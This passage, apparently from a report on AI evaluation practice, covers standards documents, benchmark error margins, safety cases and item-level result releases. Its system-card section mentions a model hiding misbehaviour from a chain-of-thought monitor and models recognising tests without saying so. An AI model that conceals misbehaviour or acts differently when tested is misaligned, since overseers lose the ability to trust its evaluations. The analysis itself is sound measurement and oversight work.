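The chapter requires causal evidence about safeguards. Developers must test how well their safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them, and must compare the risk with and without them. They must also define what level of risk they accept, add a safety margin, justify the decision to proceed and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The chapter doesn't require a numerical guarantee, and developers may express the risk as a word such as "moderate".

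Developers can rely largely on association in one case, when they compare a new model with an accepted one. The new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error, and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer then doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. This comparison assumes that the link between benchmark scores and danger also holds for the new model.

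### NIST, ISO/IEC and the international network

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark practice, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the voluntary guide covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST also acknowledges that claims about a capability often don't match what the benchmark measures.

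In February, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) published a companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, SP 2400-801, and invited comments until 22 February. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance that AI causes, so any claim about it is causal.

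The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on AI 800-2. The network's members are nine countries and the EU, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as the network's first best practice guidance. *Best Practice* gives more attention to construct validity than the EU chapter does. It says evaluators should define exactly what they are measuring, state what they leave out, and measure each component separately. They should justify their choice of tasks and compare the benchmark with existing evaluations of similar things, which is a first step towards convergent evidence. They should also check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

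However, the guidance is mostly about capabilities. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and many safety metrics, including the pathology score, are tests of this kind. It also excludes the interpretation of results, although Messick and Kane both define validity in terms of interpretation.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish joint standards under the name ISO/IEC. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must choose measurement methods that ensure valid results, but it decides how to show that they do. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from August 2023, is the only document here about formal proof. It explains how to use formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust.

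| Document | Status and date | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU safety and security chapter | Final, voluntary, July 2025 | Association, and cause for safeguards |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, January 2026 | Association |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published report, February 2026 | Statistical bounds on accuracy |
| International network's guidance | Published, voluntary, July 2026 | Association |
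| NIST SP 2400-801 | Initial public draft, November 2026 | Cause |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published standard, December 2023 | The organisation's choice |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published standard, August 2023 | Formal proof of robustness |

### Accuracy on fixed and wider question sets

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same percentage, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions.

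Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the model tries each one k times. Let W be the average variance of the model's results on a single question, which is high if the model is inconsistent. Let B be the variance, from question to question, in its chance of answering correctly. The standard errors are then

fixed set: √[W/(nk)]  and  wider set: √[B/n + W/(nk)]

In an invented example, a test has 200 questions. The model has a 95% chance of answering each of 120 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of the other 80. Its expected accuracy is 65%, W is 0.0925 and B is 0.135. The 95% margins of error, in percentage points, are as follows.

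| Attempts per question | Fixed set of 200 | Wider set of similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 | ±6.6 |
| 10 | ±1.3 | ±5.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±5.1 |

More attempts can remove all the uncertainty about the 200 questions, but bringing the margin for the wider set below 5.1 points requires more questions. A common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives a margin that is valid for the wider set but too large for the fixed set of 200.

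The choice can change whether one model seems better than another. Suppose a second model, just as consistent as the first, scores 61% with ten attempts per question, and the gap between the two models' chances of success has a standard deviation of 35 points across questions. The 4-point difference then has a margin of ±1.9 on the fixed set and ±5.2 on the wider one. The first model is clearly better at these 200 questions but may not be better at others like them. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no more capable than an accepted one, as the EU chapter allows, usually needs the wider comparison.

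Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every question together. In the simplest version, if p is the chance of a correct answer,

log[p/(1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. This method can give narrower margins of error for the wider set because it uses every model's answers to estimate each question's difficulty. It needs more assumptions, such as how difficulty varies, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

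NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one using small tables of data and the other asking whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra questions on the table task and from extra attempts at each question on the logic task.

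These methods quantify uncertainty about accuracy but don't establish what accuracy means. A developer could estimate the average pathology score on a wide set of questions to within 0.01 without knowing whether the score tracks the role of the reasoning. That set also contains only questions like those in the benchmark, and customers may ask different ones.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure with three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this cyberattack". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that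 connects the evidence to the claim.

A developer who uses a metric as evidence in a safety case has to defend its validity. Lee and colleagues distinguish several types of argument, including comparative, causal and risk-based ones, and the same metric needs different support in each. For example, a developer who claims that a new model scores better than the old one needs a metric that ranks the two correctly, but to claim that the risk is below 1%, the developer needs to know how often the metric misses a failure.

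Lee and colleagues explain why this is harder for AI than for conventional engineering. Engineers usually design a system to a specification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, that model may change without notice. Developers may also have no accepted right answer to test against, so they argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, or use a substitute such as expert consensus or the panel in the invented case.

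Suppose the developer of the pathology score wants to claim that the model's reasoning plays a part in at least 99% of the answers it gives customers. Part of the safety case might look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the argument must defend |
|---|---|---|
| High scores are rare in use. | None of 3,000 answers to sampled customer questions scores above 0.5. | The sample represents future questions, and the results are independent. |
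| A score above 0.5 is a sign of idle reasoning. | Models trained to ignore their reasoning score above 0.5. | The score reacts to the role of the reasoning, not to its length or to unfamiliar text. |
| The score catches at least 10% of this model's idle answers. | A different method checks individual answers from this model. | The other method identifies idle reasoning correctly. |
| Customers use the model that the developer tested. | The developer keeps version records and repeats the tests after updates. | Nothing important changes between tests. |

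Applying the rule of three to the first row gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of answers score above 0.5. If at least 10% of idle answers score above 0.5, then idle answers make up at most 0.1%/0.1, or 1%, of all answers. If only 5% do, the limit rises to 2% and the case fails.

The third row is therefore essential, and the developer has no evidence for it. The correlation of 0.8 is based on the averages of 20 models, so it doesn't show what share of one model's idle answers the score would catch. Even catching 10% isn't guaranteed, because a score that reacts mainly to length could miss nearly all the short idle answers. If the developer also rewards low scores in training, it has to collect the evidence in the second and third rows again.

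Writing the argument out in this way doesn't make it any stronger, but it does show a reviewer which assumption to attack.

### Validity evidence in system cards

Developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times on past coding tasks. If the flags are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 comparisons. Using real past tasks also supports external validity, at least for work inside OpenAI.

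To conclude that Astra misbehaves less, a reader also needs to know what share of each model's misbehaviour the monitor catches. If there are no false alarms and the monitor's detection rate for Astra is less than about 47% (34/73) of its rate for Sol, then Astra misbehaves more often. The detection rates probably differ, because Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought. The raw counts don't correct for this. OpenAI could estimate the two rates by planting known misbehaviour in both models' work and counting how much the monitor finds.

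One possible metric for test recognition is the share of tests in which a model says it is being tested. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, the model doesn't always mention what it recognises. The share is therefore a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, provided its remarks are genuine. Correcting it would require an estimate of how often the model recognises a test without saying so.

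The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates catastrophic risk as "low", a judgement based on many kinds of evidence. The EU chapter accepts estimates in this form. But unless a word like "low" corresponds to a rough probability, nobody can check it against later events, and readers can't tell whether two companies mean the same thing by it.

### Publishing results question by question

System cards mostly report totals and averages, which outsiders can't use to check individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should also publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score, whenever legally and ethically feasible. Every benchmark run already produces this information, but evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the overall score.

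Data on individual questions can reveal faults that don't show in an average score. Suppose ten models take a test, and the five weakest get a certain question right while the five strongest get it wrong. The answer key is probably wrong, or the question is misleading. Desai and colleagues needed question-level data to find the two-word answers in a benchmark that accepted only single words. Researchers can also use this data to test whether questions meant to measure the same ability produce related results, which is evidence about the test's internal structure.

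To show that such releases are feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so some datasets support much firmer conclusions than others. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.5 between one question and the overall score has an approximate 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.85, which is too wide to judge whether the question is a good one.

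One objection is the amount of work involved. Storing text is easy, but research groups record their results in different formats, and the paper acknowledges that no single group has the resources to collect, standardise and update them all. It proposes a shared format and describes an AI-assisted converter that is still in development. These would reduce the work for each developer, though someone would still have to maintain the collection.

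Contamination is a more serious problem. If developers train models on published questions, deliberately or not, later scores may reflect memory instead of ability. The international network's guidance therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. Evaluators could publish each question only after they stop using it, or release the results under code numbers and keep the text secret. With code numbers, outsiders could still find questions with strange results, but they couldn't read them to find out why.

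Some results are also dangerous to publish. Publishing a biological weapons test in full could release hazardous instructions, and the results of an attack on a model's safeguards could show others how to repeat it. The EU chapter lets developers remove sensitive material from public summaries and give the AI Office more detail. Developers must give the office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks.

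Five sample questions show what a test looks like but are too few to audit it. If 10% of a test's questions are faulty, five random samples have a 59% chance of including none of them. The office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For tests that are too dangerous to publish, giving the full results to a few trusted outside auditors seems a better compromise than complete secrecy or full release.

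For each question, the developer of the pathology score could release the score, the number of tokens in the reasoning and whether the answer was correct, without publishing the reasoning itself. Other researchers could then check whether the score mostly tracks the length of the reasoning.
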